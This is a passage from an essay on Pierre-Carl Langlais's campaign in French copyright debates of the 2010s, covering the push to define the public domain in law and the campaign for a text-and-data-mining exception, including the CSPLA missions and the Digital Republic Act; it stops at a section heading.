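# Pierre-Carl Langlais's early advocacy for the public domain and text-and-data-mining rights

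## Langlais, his blog and the French copyright rules he wanted to change

Pierre-Carl Langlais is a French researcher in information and communication studies who campaigned in the 2010s for two changes to copyright law. He wanted Parliament to protect the public domain by statute. The public domain consists of works and information that are free of copyright, either because the term has expired or because they were never protectable. He also wanted a right to text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital texts and data to find patterns, trends and correlations. French politicians took up both subjects in the debates that led to the Digital Republic Act (Loi pour une République numérique) of 7 October 2016. Langlais has since co-founded the AI company Pleias, according to Mozilla's profile *Pierre-Carl Langlais*.

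Langlais made his case on his research blog, Sciences communes, where he wrote for himself, and in two reports he wrote for public bodies with the librarian and jurist Lionel Maurel. He also spoke at hearings for SavoirsCom1, a French collective that campaigns for the knowledge commons, meaning information that a community shares and maintains under rules that keep it open to use. These three roles overlap a good deal, but the collective's statements are not necessarily his own.

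### Wikipedia and the financial press

Langlais began editing the French Wikipedia in December 2006, at seventeen, under the name Alexander Doria. In a 2014 CV, he counted four of the site's about 1,500 "good articles" as his own: one on Franz Liszt and three on minor Greek philosophers. Other editors elected him an administrator in October 2012. From 2011 he also wrote about the encyclopedia for the news site Rue89, where he estimated that he averaged 10,000 to 30,000 readers. The French and foreign press picked up his April 2013 article on an attempt by the DCRI, then France's domestic intelligence service, to have a Wikipedia page removed.

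In 2011 Langlais started a doctorate at CELSA, the Sorbonne's school of communication, on the stock-market column in French national dailies from 1830 to 2012. He finished in 2015. According to Internet Policy Review's *Pierre-Carl Langlais*, he used computational methods, and the thesis won the 2016 prize of the main French learned society in the field. He was therefore using computers to analyse newspapers, the older of which had long been out of copyright. This work plausibly led him to advocate for both the public domain and text-and-data-mining rights, though his years on Wikipedia would explain at least the first equally well.

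His CV also lists his political work, with dates. On 31 October 2013 he chaired a study day on the public domain at the National Assembly. In January 2014 he and Maurel wrote a report on the legal status of "content mining" for the CSPLA, the council that advises the French culture ministry on copyright. In February they wrote one for Etalab, the government's open-data office, on the reuse of public-sector information. On 6 February 2014 he spoke on access to cultural data before a Senate committee of inquiry into administrative documents and public data.

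Proposals on copyright tend to pass through the Higher Council for Literary and Artistic Property (CSPLA), though it has no vote on legislation. For a contested subject, it sets up a "mission" under a chair and a rapporteur, who write a report with recommendations. Martin and de Carvalho (2014), both practising lawyers, did this for TDM in *Mission sur l'exploration de données*. A second mission, under the law professor Pierre Sirinelli, reported in December 2014 on how to revise the EU's copyright directive. *What is text and data mining?* records that Sirinelli's report singled out TDM among the activities for which people were demanding new exceptions.

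### SavoirsCom1

Maurel and another librarian, Silvère Mercier, launched the collective SavoirsCom1 in September 2012. Mercier already had a blog about digital services in libraries, and Maurel had one about copyright, S.I.Lex. He and other contributors later made a book from it, *S.I.Lex, le blog revisité*. The fullest outside account of the collective is *Domaine public et biens communs de la connaissance* (Tisserant, 2014), a dissertation for the French library curators' diploma. Tisserant interviewed nine members and eleven other professionals from libraries, archives and museums. According to Tisserant, the founders considered the established library associations slow and politically timid, and wanted to argue about knowledge in general instead of the interests of libraries.

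SavoirsCom1 had no legal status as an association, and newcomers needed a member to sponsor them. In principle, members took turns running the site and approved every text before it appeared, but several librarians outside the group told Tisserant that the founders had too much control over it. Most posts carried only the collective's logo, so readers could not tell who wrote them. An unsigned communiqué is therefore good evidence of what SavoirsCom1 wanted but weak evidence of what Langlais thought, unless he made the same point elsewhere under his own name.

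The collective wanted net neutrality, protection of personal data, open public data, free access to research and to public-domain material, a right to share works non-commercially, and an end to digital locks. In October 2012 it backed the idea of a French law on the public domain. It also fought BnF-Partenariats, a subsidiary through which the National Library of France had signed digitisation agreements, and accused the library of privatising the public domain. Tisserant describes the tone of its posts as polemical and often mocking. This approach at least got the group a hearing, and Maurel and Mercier appeared before a government inquiry into digital culture and before the National Assembly. Their appearances annoyed some colleagues, who thought the professional associations should have had that attention. Langlais, a member from 2012 and not a librarian, spoke for the group at the CSPLA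 and in the Senate.

### Exclusive rights and the closed list

Copyright gives an author exclusive rights over a work from the moment of creation, without registration. The economic rights cover copying the work and communicating it to the public, and authors commonly transfer them to a publisher. Anyone else needs the rightsholder's permission unless a copyright exception, such as those for quotation and parody, allows the use.

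National parliaments in the European Union cannot freely create such exceptions. The EU's 2001 copyright directive (2001/29/EC) contains a closed list of one compulsory exception, for temporary technical copies, and twenty that each member state may choose to adopt. A parliament that wanted to permit a new practice had to fit it under one of these exceptions or wait for the EU to amend the list. American judges have more room because the fair use doctrine lets them assess unforeseen uses case by case.

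The list mattered to Langlais because a computer has to copy a text before it can analyse it. A historian with lawful access to ten thousand articles may read them all, but downloading them to run a program over them is reproduction, which in principle needs either consent or an exception. In a later study, *Les robots sont-ils des lecteurs comme les autres ?* (2018, "Are robots readers like any other?"), Langlais judged that such copying without the rightsholders' agreement was very likely illegal, and that the 2001 directive was too restrictive to allow it without explicit reform.

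In addition to copyright, a separate EU database right lets the maker of a database forbid the extraction of substantial parts of it. The right dates from a 1996 directive, which France wrote into its own law in 1998. Naegelen (2015), a university librarian from Toulouse, explains in the talk *Loi pour une République numérique* that the maker must show a substantial investment of money, equipment or labour in the contents. The database does not have to be original. The right lasts fifteen years, and each new substantial investment restarts the term.

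If a library scans several thousand nineteenth-century novels that are out of copyright, nobody can demand payment from a reader who copies one of them. But if the library has invested enough in the collection, it can claim a right to stop someone from taking a substantial part of it. Tisserant cites the legal notice of Gallica, the National Library's digital collection, as an example of a library relying on this right. Naegelen thought the right also gave publishers more control over the results of research. The right is unlikely to affect a reader who looks up one item, but it can stop someone who mines a corpus, because they usually want all of it.

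### A public domain without a definition

Economic rights normally last for seventy years after the author's death. France extended the term from fifty years to seventy in 1997, following a 1993 EU directive. Some works are protected for longer, through extensions for the two world wars and thirty extra years for authors who "died for France".

French law has no positive description of what happens afterwards. As Tisserant points out, the words "public domain" appear in the Intellectual Property Code, in the two articles on wartime extensions, but legislators never defined them. Judges and scholars have instead defined the public domain by reference to the author's rights, as the state of free use that begins when those rights run out. The French call this a definition *en creux*, meaning that it describes something only through what surrounds it. Legislators wrote the code to say what authors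 own, so they had no need to describe the rest.

Lawyers therefore disagree about what the remainder contains. Some include ideas, facts, official texts and works too unoriginal for copyright. Others reserve the term "public domain" for works whose protection has expired and call everything else the "common stock" (*fonds commun*). A few deny that French copyright law has a public domain at all. One school would bring it under Article 714 of the Civil Code, which covers things that belong to nobody and whose use is common to all, but critics reply that the article gives little protection against, for instance, a trademark claim.

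In France, an author's moral rights to have a work attributed and its integrity respected never expire, so heirs can invoke them against a publisher or an adapter centuries later. Tisserant calls this the main obstacle to fully free reuse of old works.

The French term *domaine public* also has a second meaning that is easily confused with the copyright one. In administrative law, it refers to public property that serves the public or a public service, including museum collections and rare library books. The state owns this property and cannot sell it, whereas nobody owns the public domain of copyright. A Voltaire manuscript can belong to both, since the paper is state property and the text is free for all, but it is harder to say where a scan of it belongs. In Tisserant's interviews, supporters of SavoirsCom1 and their critics each accused the other side of confusing the two meanings. Money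 was at stake, because a library that treats its image files as public property has an argument for charging those who reuse them commercially.

### Knowledge as a commons

Langlais and his allies described what they were defending as "commons", a term that came from land. Hervé Le Crosnier explains that traditional commons are local social arrangements around a natural resource, such as a fishery, a forest or an irrigation network. Elinor Ostrom, the American political scientist who won a Nobel prize for her work on commons, showed that users could often manage such resources themselves, and later extended the analysis to knowledge. *Naissance du collectif SavoirsCom1* (Nonolapéro, 2012) reproduces the founding text of SavoirsCom1, which likewise defines commons as resources that people want to share, together with the forms of governance that make the sharing possible and protect the resource.

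The idea of a commons does not transfer easily from land to knowledge. A text, unlike a pasture, is not damaged by heavy use. The danger to knowledge comes from enclosure, a term for the fencing-off of common land in early modern England. Maurel (2015) put the term at the centre of the argument in *Comprendre les risques d'enclosure des communs de la connaissance*. Governance is the other difficulty. Wikipedia fits the definition of a commons well, since its editors have rules, sanctions and a licence, but the public domain is meant to have no community in charge of it and no rules of use. Tisserant found that members of SavoirsCom1 did not always distinguish the public domain from the commons, and one interviewee said outright that the public domain is a commons.

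Langlais applied the idea chiefly to Wikipedia and to science, and he made a historical argument about science. Naegelen cites two posts from Sciences communes, whose titles translate as "When did scientific articles stop being commons?" and "How did scientific journals become intellectual property?", alongside a chronology. The first journals appeared in 1665. An Anglo-French treaty of 1852, the Berne Convention of 1886 and its Berlin revision of 1908 gradually limited the sharing of articles, and the large scientific publishers then closed off most of what was left. On this view, exclusive rights over research are fairly recent, and loosening them would restore an older practice. Langlais gave a related talk in October 2015 on whether automated extraction would become a commons "(again)", according to the list of his work kept by GRIPIC, his research laboratory. He also applied the principle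 to his own writing. Naegelen labels both posts CC0, the waiver by which an author gives up all the rights that the law allows.

### The Digital Republic bill and its open-access article

Axelle Lemaire, the secretary of state for digital affairs, put a draft of the bill online for public comment in September and October 2015. The government published the bill on 9 December without the draft's definition of a "common information domain" (information and works free of exclusive rights) and without a TDM exception. The National Assembly debated and passed it between 19 and 26 January 2016. The Senate passed an amended version in the spring, and the two chambers then agreed on a common text. The resulting Act of 7 October 2016 included a TDM exception.

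One provision lasted from the consultation, where it was Article 9, to the Act, where it became Article 30. Gruson-Daniel (2019) made it the focus of a doctoral thesis on the meanings of "open" in science. It addresses a common situation in which a researcher on a public salary signs an exclusive contract with a journal and may then no longer post the article online. Under the December text, authors whose research was at least half publicly funded could put the accepted manuscript online free of charge, whatever the contract said. They could do so after six months in science, technology and medicine or twelve in the humanities and social sciences, or sooner if the publisher made the article free earlier. Nobody could use the posted version for commercial publishing. The enacted wording, which Maurel (2021) quotes, made the two periods maximums.

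The Council of State, the government's legal adviser, had advised against the measure. It reasoned that a rule overriding contracts binds only on French territory, whereas an article posted online is available everywhere. The government kept the measure anyway. Germany had passed a similar right in 2013, with a twelve-month delay for every discipline. In its *Fiche Open Access* (2017), CNNum, France's digital advisory council, welcomed the shorter limits and a companion rule that made published data from publicly funded research free to reuse.

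Langlais supported the article. He wrote a post entitled "Towards a law for open access", with a subtitle about how the digital bill could change the conditions of publication. His reasons are clearest in the earlier *France signs a five-year national deal with Elsevier*, where Langlais (2014) reported that the country had just committed €172 million to the largest scientific publisher. He found the contrast with the Netherlands disturbing, since the Dutch were rebuffing the same company and considering a policy of full open access. The new right gave authors a way around the paywall if they deposited their manuscripts, but it did not cancel such deals and left the articles themselves under copyright. In 2016 the Ministry of Research commissioned a report from Langlais on the future of open access.

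## The case for writing the public domain into law

On 21 November 2013 the deputy Isabelle Attard and sixteen colleagues tabled a bill to put a definition of the public domain into the Intellectual Property Code. They argued in *Proposition de loi visant à consacrer le domaine public* (Attard, Abeille and colleagues, 2013) that defining the public domain only as whatever copyright does not protect weakened it and kept it from serving its purpose of giving new authors, publishers, teachers and researchers something to build on.

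The advocates argued that few people have a strong reason to defend the public domain in court. A copyright owner can sue people who copy the work and has a financial reason to do so, but nobody takes the owner's place when the copyright expires. Thousands of people may want to use the work, but each loses little if wrongly told that they need permission, so few will sue. Meanwhile, whoever makes the false claim may collect fees for years and risks only having to stop. The advocates therefore wanted the code to state positively what belongs to everyone, so that a judge could apply the rule directly. They also wanted false claims to be void or, in the stricter versions, a crime.

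In *Amendement No 4*, Attard, Coronado and colleagues (2016) used the legal scholar Jason Mazzone's term "copyfraud" for claims of exclusive rights over works in the public domain. Their example was the département of the Dordogne, which claimed copyright in reproductions of the Lascaux cave paintings, whose painters had died 17,000 years earlier. They compared this to giving the owner of a photocopier new rights because someone had used it to copy a Victor Hugo novel.

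Not all of their examples were fraud in this sense. Attard also complained that Arthur Conan Doyle's heirs had registered "Sherlock Holmes" as a trademark and could use it against a film or a play. A trademark is a real right, even if its owner uses it to prolong an expired copyright. The 2013 bill separated plainly abusive claims from those made possible by France's complicated rules on database rights, public property and public-sector information. Defining the public domain in law may be enough to defeat a false claim, but to override a valid right of another kind, such as a trademark, the law must also give the public domain priority over it.

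### A museum's photograph

Suppose a public museum posts a photograph of a painting by an artist who died in 1850 and marks the photograph "all rights reserved". A publisher wants to use the photograph on a book cover.

Under existing law the painting is free to use, but the photograph may not be. The photograph has its own copyright if it is original, meaning it bears the stamp of the photographer's personality. A photographer who copies a painting faithfully tries to leave no such stamp, so the museum's claim looks weak. But only a court can settle the point, and the publisher has to choose between paying a fee and risking a lawsuit. The museum can also rely on its website's terms of use or, against someone who copies a large part of the collection, on the database right. If the publisher goes to court and wins, the museum loses a fee it was never entitled to, and no specific offence covers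 the claim itself.

Attard's bill would have changed the outcome at almost every point. A faithful two-dimensional reproduction of a public-domain work would also have been in the public domain, and any contract term to the contrary would have been void. Database makers could not have stopped people from extracting public-domain works from their databases. Museums could have banned visitors from photographing such works only where conservation required it, and could not have blocked commercial reuse of the copies. Anyone who obstructed free reuse, or wrongly claimed rights, would have faced a year in prison and a fine of €100,000, so the museum's lawyers would presumably have taken the notice down.

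The definition changes little by itself, because it declares that the painting is free, which was already true. The rule on reproductions frees the photograph, and the penalty deters the notice. The government later took up the definition without the rule or the penalty.

The bill also went well beyond protecting works already in the public domain. It would have placed civil servants' works there on publication, ended moral rights at the same time as economic rights, and abolished the wartime copyright extensions. According to its full title, the bill was meant to widen the public domain as well as defend it. Rightsholders therefore had some reason to doubt later assurances that defining the public domain would leave copyright unchanged.

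### Langlais's part in 2013 and 2014

On 31 October 2013, three weeks before Attard tabled the bill, Langlais chaired the study day on the public domain at the National Assembly. According to GRIPIC, in 2014 he published "Le domaine public consacré par la loi" ("The public domain enshrined in law") in *Bibliothèque(s)*, the journal of the Association of French Librarians. The title uses the same verb as the bill, *consacrer*. In February 2014 he appeared at the Senate for SavoirsCom1 to discuss access to cultural data, a related subject because museums and libraries were charging for the reuse of their digital files.

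The dates and wording suggest a connection with Attard's bill, but this is an inference, because Attard and colleagues name neither Langlais nor SavoirsCom1, a collective that had supported a law on the public domain since 2012. They cite an official report that Pierre Lescure delivered to the government in May 2013. According to the deputy Louwagie's summary in *Question écrite n° 44170*, Lescure's mission had already recommended a positive definition of the public domain and a rule that faithful reproductions of public-domain works belong to it. Langlais was promoting the idea at the Assembly just before the bill appeared, but the bill's main provisions could have come from Lescure's report.

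### Draft article 8

The idea reached the government's own legislation in 2015. Article 8 of the draft Digital Republic bill defined a "common information domain" with three components:

- information, facts, ideas, principles, methods and discoveries that someone had lawfully made public, unless a specific right or a contract protected them;
- works, designs, inventions and databases whose legal protection had expired;
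- information from administrative documents that public bodies had published.

All of these would have become "common things" under Article 714 of the Civil Code. Nobody could have held an exclusive right over them "as such" or restricted their common use, except by exercising an author's moral right. Approved associations could have sued to stop infringements of the public domain. The article contained no criminal penalty and no rule about reproductions.

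Associations of authors, publishers and record producers called for its removal during the online consultation. The CSPLA quickly set up a mission under the lawyer Jean Martin, who had also chaired its mission on TDM. Martin and Beaufils (2015) reported on 30 October in *Rapport de la mission sur les enjeux de la définition*. Their list of people heard includes Lionel Maurel, on behalf of the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, and two representatives of Wikimédia France, but not Langlais.

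They found that the definition left the foundations of copyright intact, since a work would enter the common domain only after its protection had expired. They were more worried about the ban on restricting common use. They asked whether the private owner of a seventeenth-century painting would break the law by refusing to let strangers see it, and whether the National Library would do so by reserving fragile manuscripts for a few researchers. The ban also seemed to conflict with another bill then before Parliament, which let libraries and museums charge for the reuse of digitised works. Supporters of the article objected to the exception for contracts, because it let two parties agree to remove public information from the common domain.

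Martin and Beaufils also discussed a case similar to that of the museum's photograph. They suggested that the law could guarantee access to the original instead of forbidding claims over copies. A museum could then restrict reproduction of the pictures on its website if it let others photograph the paintings. On this reading, the museum could have kept its "all rights reserved" notice, and the publisher would have had to send a photographer. They concluded that the article would have only a limited effect, which seems right.

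### The rightsholders' objections

When the CSPLA discussed the report on 3 November, most of the rightsholders who spoke wanted the article withdrawn (CSPLA, *Compte rendu de la séance plénière du 3 novembre 2015*, 2015). Christine de Mazières, of the publishers' association SNE, thought that it either added nothing or hid worrying intentions, and pointed out that no other European country had adopted such a concept. David El Sayegh, of the music rights society SACEM, considered it dangerous. An earlier draft, leaked in June, would have let authors give up their rights irrevocably with a click, and he expected this "consented" public domain to return once the law contained a definition that Parliament could expand. Online platforms could then impose the waiver on creators in their standard terms.

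Thomas Fourmeux, speaking for two librarians' associations, answered that Creative Commons licences already let people contribute to the public domain voluntarily. El Sayegh replied that such a licence grants certain uses of a work that remains under copyright, whereas the draft had provided for a permanent waiver. He was right about the difference, and the article's supporters later changed their text to reflect it.

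Hubert Tilliet, of the dramatists' society SACD, objected to the drafting of the article, which put methods and discoveries beside literary works. He predicted a mass of litigation as judges weighed its principles against those of the code. Martin and Beaufils had offered some reassurance about litigation, since associations whose statutes covered the subject could already sue and the clause on associations mostly restated the law. But the latest version they had seen also let any interested person sue. Rightsholders feared that a broad reading of those words would multiply lawsuits, and the mission suggested adding a conciliation procedure if the right to sue was widened. If associations can already sue, the case for the article is also weaker, because the public domain is less defenceless than its advocates maintained, though it still lacks a clear rule for associations to invoke.

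Several speakers argued that existing remedies were enough. Pascal Rogard, also of the SACD, said that people regularly claimed rights in Molière's *L'Avare* after changing three lines, and that the law already dealt with them. The law professor Valérie-Laure Bénabou replied that the rules against abuse of copyright apply only to people who hold a copyright, whereas the article concerned things that no copyright protected. Companies that digitise old works can control them through contracts and technical locks without needing copyright, and users then lose copyright's exceptions too.

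Rightsholders feared that defining the public domain in law would weaken copyright. Their fear was partly about principle, since they thought judges might come to treat the public domain as the rule and copyright as the exception. Martin called this fear legitimate but observed that nobody can infringe a copyright that does not exist, and he preferred to improve the text.

Money was a more concrete difficulty. Fourmeux cited the National Library and the Louvre, which he said treated the photographs on its site as new works. Harold Codant, speaking for the library, replied that it charged only for commercial reuse and that the income kept its reproduction service going. When Fourmeux asked whether the fees covered the cost of digitisation, Codant admitted that they did not.

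Two days later, rightsholders met the government at Matignon, the prime minister's office. The free-software association April republished an extract from Next INpact in which the journalist Marc Rees reported that the government would withdraw article 8 "for now". The bill that ministers adopted in December did not contain article 8.

### Amendment AC13 and the vote in the chamber

Deputies brought the definition back within weeks. *Avis sur le projet de loi pour une République numérique* (Bréhier, 2016) reproduces the debate of 12 January in the Assembly's culture committee, where Bréhier was rapporteur. Attard reminded the committee that 80% of votes in the online consultation had favoured article 8, and 98% had favoured proposals against copyfraud. Because participants chose to take part, these figures show how strongly supporters had mobilised but are weak evidence of wider public opinion.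 Bréhier wanted more time to settle the wording. The committee rejected Attard's two versions but, against Bréhier's advice, adopted amendment AC13 by the deputy Christian Paul. It also adopted Paul's companion amendment, which let rightsholders place their own works in the common domain.

Paul, Amirshahi and colleagues (2016), in *Amendement No AC13*, copied most of article 8, including the right of approved associations to sue, but left out the phrase that made an exception for information protected by a specific right or a contract. This closed the gap that had worried the article's supporters, but it also removed a reassurance to its opponents.

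This success was limited because the culture committee only gave an opinion on the bill. The Law committee was responsible for the text, and it rejected both Attard's version and *Amendement No CL117*, in which Batho and Grandguillaume (2016) had kept the exception. Bréhier therefore had to table AC13 again in the chamber on behalf of the culture committee, which had overruled him.

In the chamber on 21 January, Attard insisted that the proposal had nothing to do with copyright and protected only what came after it, according to the Assemblée nationale (2016). Patrick Bloche, who chaired the culture committee, interjected that it did concern copyright. Attard's amendment restored the prison term and the fine. Paul, Amirshahi and colleagues (2016) were more conciliatory in *Amendement No 610*. They stated that no extra works would enter the public domain, and they replaced the open-ended declaration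 by authors with a permissive licence, which lets anyone reuse a work, usually on condition of crediting its author. Authors could then grant permissions without giving up their copyright, which met El Sayegh's objection. The deputies rejected both amendments. The committee's version did not become law either, and the Act of October 2016 contains no definition of the public domain or of a common information domain.

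### Freedom of panorama

At the same sitting, the Assembly did agree to a small exception for photographs of public art. Freedom of panorama is the right to publish pictures of buildings and sculptures that stand permanently in public places, even while they are under copyright. It is an exception to copyright, whereas a definition of the public domain concerns works that copyright does not cover. But the two campaigns had many of the same supporters, and the visual artists' society ADAGP had opposed article 8 partly because it expected panorama amendments to follow.

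The culture committee had voted for an exception that did not limit commercial use. Bréhier objected that artists depended on many small payments, and that ADAGP distributed €27 million a year among about 10,000 of them. The chamber preferred a narrower text, which the Assemblée nationale's *Articles, amendements et annexes* (2016) reproduces. It covered only works of architecture and sculpture on the public highway, and only pictures that private individuals made for non-profit purposes. The final Act likewise excluded commercial use, without defining it. This made the exception useless to Wikipedia, whose licence lets anyone reuse its pictures commercially.

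Langlais studied the controversy with Mélanie Dulong de Rosnay, a researcher at the CNRS, the French national research centre. In *Public artworks and the freedom of panorama controversy* (Dulong de Rosnay and Langlais, 2017), they combined legal analysis with text mining to examine, among other things, whether Wikipedia's volunteers had shaped press coverage. They collected 136 French articles from the press database Europresse and 115 articles from Google News, 53 of them in English. They divided the French and English texts into forty-word segments and used software to group segments in which the same words tended to occur together.

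The French segments fell into three groups of similar size. Specialist outlets with detailed legal coverage dominated the first, and general newspapers that reprinted agency reports dominated the second. The third included different types of publication, and its typical words concerned Wikipedia, free licences and commercial use. As a test, the researchers added texts by Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in the country, and the software placed them firmly in the third group. The English articles had no comparable group. The researchers found no article in either language that was clearly in favour of copyright over public art.

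In the test, journalists and Wikimedians used the same vocabulary, which would also happen if reporters simply quoted the association. The case for influence therefore rests partly on chronology. The researchers found no French article that used the phrase *liberté de panorama* before 2011, the year the president of Wikimédia France argued for the idea in *Le Monde*. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The software could not classify about a fifth of the French segments, and only four of the 27 outlets were significantly associated with a group.

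The researchers disclosed that one of them was a founding member and former president of Communia, an association for the digital public domain, and that the other belonged to Wikimedia France. Both organisations were campaigning for the exception. They did not mention there that Langlais had written about Wikipedia for Rue89, one of the outlets in the French corpus.

Dulong de Rosnay and Langlais wrote that their fellow advocates had confused works *on* the public domain, in the sense of public space, with works *in* it, and had wrongly presented restrictions on the former as copyfraud. They described the positive definition as an interpretation that was "not widespread", and judged that all the favourable coverage had at most helped to secure a very limited exception. As a solution, they suggested recognising Wikipedia as a public-service memory institution with its own exception, which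 would not extend to companies reusing its pictures.

The campaigners even lost some ground in 2016. Parliament declined to forbid new exclusive rights over the public domain, and a heritage law that July created one by requiring prior authorisation for the commercial use of images of buildings on the "national domains", a group of historic state properties. The requirement covered buildings that had long been out of copyright.

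## The campaign for a right to mine texts and data

The campaigners got an exception for text and data mining (TDM) into the Digital Republic Act, though not a definition of the public domain. They wanted researchers to be free to run a program over any text they could already lawfully read, without asking or paying the publisher again. Parliament granted part of this in 2016, on conditions that left the exception largely unusable. French researchers had to wait until 2021 for a more dependable rule, which came from the European Union.

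### Counting cities in scientific articles

Martin and de Carvalho, who carried out the CSPLA's mission on TDM, used a small project to show where the law hinders TDM. In the project, a researcher wants to know which cities a set of scientific articles mention, and how often.

The researcher first lists the articles and checks that the university subscribes to them, which raises no copyright problem. The researcher then downloads them. To search an article for city names, a program needs at least a temporary copy on the machine where it runs, and that copy counts as a reproduction. If the articles are in a publisher's database, downloading a large share of them is also a substantial extraction, which the publisher can forbid under the database right. Taking a few articles at a time may not help, because French law also lets the maker of a database stop repeated small extractions that clearly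 exceed normal use.

The researcher then cleans the material, for instance by converting PDF files to XML, which makes another copy. Next, the software compares the text with a list of city names and applies rules to recognise names missing from the list and to tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas. It may make more copies as it does this, but copyright does not cover the comparison itself.

The result is a bar chart showing how many times the articles mention each city. The researcher can publish it freely because it contains none of the articles' sentences. Printing the passages that name the cities could infringe copyright, because even a short extract can be protected if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. The researcher will probably also want to keep the corpus so that others can check the count, but a permanent copy is harder to justify than a temporary one.

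Martin and de Carvalho thought that miners could rarely rely on the compulsory exception for temporary technical copies in the EU's 2001 copyright directive. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a transient copy must disappear automatically once it has served its purpose, whereas a researcher decides when to delete a corpus. The copies must also have no economic value of their own, but mining produces something that the articles alone do not offer. French legislators had also excluded databases from the exception, although the directive did not require this.

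The court had since relaxed one of these conditions. According to CSPLA's *Compte rendu de la séance plénière du 18 novembre 2014* (2014), the law professor Valérie-Laure Bénabou told the council about the court's *Meltwater* judgment of June 2014, under which copies incidental to a technical process need not also be transient. But the other two obstacles remained, and either could defeat the city project.

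### "The right to read is the right to mine"

Advocates of mining thought it absurd that the legality of mining should depend on copies nobody reads. Their slogan was "the right to read is the right to mine." They argued that if a university's researchers may lawfully read ten thousand articles, they should also be allowed to analyze them by computer.

SavoirsCom1 argued to the CSPLA's mission that copyright protects the original expression of information but not the information itself, which is all a miner wants. It also argued that researchers have always extracted and summarised what others have written, and that computers change only the scale of this work. The collective quoted the legal scholar Michel Vivant, who accepted that a technical copy is a reproduction but asked whether the law, as a means of regulating society, should concern itself with such copies.

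Langlais and Maurel appeared before the mission, and in January 2014 they wrote their report on the legal status of "content mining" for the CSPLA. To support the claim that mining does not harm rightsholders and so requires no compensation, Martin and de Carvalho cite a summary on SavoirsCom1's website that is very probably this report, since it has the same date and subject. They attribute the two arguments above to the collective without naming anyone. Langlais and Maurel may well have written those passages too, but this is an inference.

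Couperin, the consortium that negotiates universities' journal subscriptions, and ADBU, the association of university library directors, made a similar case at greater length in *CSPLA*, a submission of April 2014. They pointed out that philologists had long compiled concordances, which list every occurrence of a word in a text, and called this text mining by hand. They admitted that automation can sometimes turn an old activity into a new one. France had passed its data-protection law because computers made it easy to combine files about people and so threaten their freedom. But they argued that mining articles was different because it harmed nobody.

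The central question is therefore whether mining harms publishers. If it doesn't, there is little reason to treat it differently from reading. Publishers saw two possible losses. Users might leak the files they had downloaded, and companies might build profitable products on other people's work without paying. Martin described mining as "parasitic" in the report's preface, but added that miners also invest heavily in their own tools. The second loss is unlikely when a public researcher counts cities, but it is a stronger objection to a right that includes businesses.

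Some users told the mission that mining already fell outside copyright because it did not use works for the purpose that copyright protects. They cited a case about the documentary *Être et avoir*, in which France's highest civil court rejected a claim over protected teaching illustrations because they appeared only briefly as part of the classroom décor. However, a court could accept that incidental use and still reject the deliberate copying of thousands of whole articles. Martin and de Carvalho concluded that copying protected works to mine them without permission was infringement, so the slogan was more useful as an argument for changing the law than as a defence in court.

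### Why not simply buy a licence?

Publishers offered to deal with mining through contracts, either by adding terms to existing subscriptions or through collecting societies. The largest groups told the mission that they received fewer than ten requests a year and saw no need for legislation. They also pointed out that mining required servers and interfaces, which someone had to pay for and which a copyright exception would not provide.

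Fewer than ten requests could mean that few researchers wanted to mine, or that asking was not worth the trouble. The standard example of this difficulty was Text2genome, which compiled three million publications to map the human genome. Its researchers spent three years negotiating access with publishers one by one.

Couperin and ADBU examined the mining terms in a national licence that Couperin had just negotiated with Elsevier. Researchers could download 10,000 articles a week, and only through Elsevier's own interface. At that rate, downloading three million articles would take nearly six years. Researchers could publish extracts of up to 350 words, but only under a licence that barred commercial use. French and European law set no fixed length for a quotation, and Couperin and ADBU noted that their own first footnote, which quoted the economist Thomas Piketty, exceeded Elsevier's limit.

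A higher weekly limit would still have left other problems. Researchers often need to search several publishers' articles together, along with material from the web, and no single licence covered them all. When a hypothesis fails, they have to mine the same articles again to test a new one. Elsevier's competitor Springer required researchers to describe each project in an online form and then decided whether to allow it, which gave it some control over research it did not fund. Some publishers said that limits protected their servers, but the open-access publisher PLoS, which let people mine freely, reported no server problems.

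Supporters preferred an exception because it would apply to every publisher at once and nobody would have to approve the project. The Conseil national du numérique, France's digital advisory council, gave the best answer to the fear of leaks in its briefing *La fouille de textes et de données*. It suggested that a trusted third party could hold the copies, a role for which the National Library had already volunteered.

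### The Elsevier agreement

Langlais returned to the national licence later that year, in a blog post of 6 November 2014 and then in a longer article on Rue89 with Rayna Stamboliyska, a fellow member of Open Knowledge France. They released the agreement, under which the €172 million would buy 476 universities, hospitals and other public institutions five years of access to about 2,000 journals. The February plan had covered 642 institutions for €188 million. The price per institution had therefore risen from about €293,000 to €361,000, although the ministry could present the new total as a saving.

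The agreement cited Elsevier's exclusive distribution rights to justify the lack of a competitive tender. Langlais and Stamboliyska accepted that the negotiators had little choice, since a researcher who needs a particular article cannot buy it from anyone else. But they objected that the public paid twice, once for the research and again to read it, and feared that the deal would remove for five years any incentive for an ambitious open-access policy.

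They did not discuss mining. The terms described above come from the libraries' submission in April, and Elsevier could have changed them before the first payment in September. But the article's point about monopoly also applies to mining. A university that dislikes one publisher's mining terms cannot get the same articles from a competitor, so publishers have little commercial reason to improve their terms.

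### The CSPLA advises against an exception

Martin and de Carvalho delivered their report in July 2014. They agreed with the campaigners that individual permissions were unsuitable for projects with thousands of sources, and that no existing exception gave researchers enough legal certainty. But they recommended that each industry first try to regulate itself, with a review after two years to decide whether Parliament should act. Martin wrote that in the French tradition an exception was a last resort.

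The mission had heard from libraries and researchers, but no organisation representing either group sat on its steering committee. Seven of the twelve members came from publishers, their trade associations or a collecting society, including a representative of Reed Elsevier, Elsevier's parent company. The committee's makeup may help to explain why the mission still preferred to wait, but it does not invalidate the legal analysis, which conceded a good deal to users.

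In CSPLA's *Rapport d'activité 2014* (2015), the council's president, Pierre-François Racine, summarised the mission as concluding that a new exception would not be advisable for the time being. Such mission reports mainly represent their authors' views, and the council does not have to adopt them. The culture ministry (Ministère de la Culture et de la Communication) continued to look for practical arrangements. In early 2016, as Parliament worked on the digital bill, the ministry announced its *Mission confiée à Charles Huot pour faciliter le recours à la fouille* (2016). Huot, an executive at the text-mining company TEMIS, had sat on the steering committee.

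Martin and de Carvalho also had a legal reason to wait, since they thought only the EU could add mining to the 2001 directive's closed list of exceptions. The Conseil national du numérique replied that the United Kingdom had introduced a mining exception in 2014 by extending the exception for teaching and research, and that the European Commission had not taken the country to court.

The British precedent was useful politically but did not settle the legal question. The directive's exception is for "illustration" in teaching or scientific research, whereas counting words in thousands of articles is analysis. The Commission's inaction did not prove that the British law was valid either. But if France wanted to act before the EU did, the exception was its most plausible legal basis. It applied only to non-commercial purposes, so a French law based on it would have to leave out businesses.

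### From amendment CE78 to article 38

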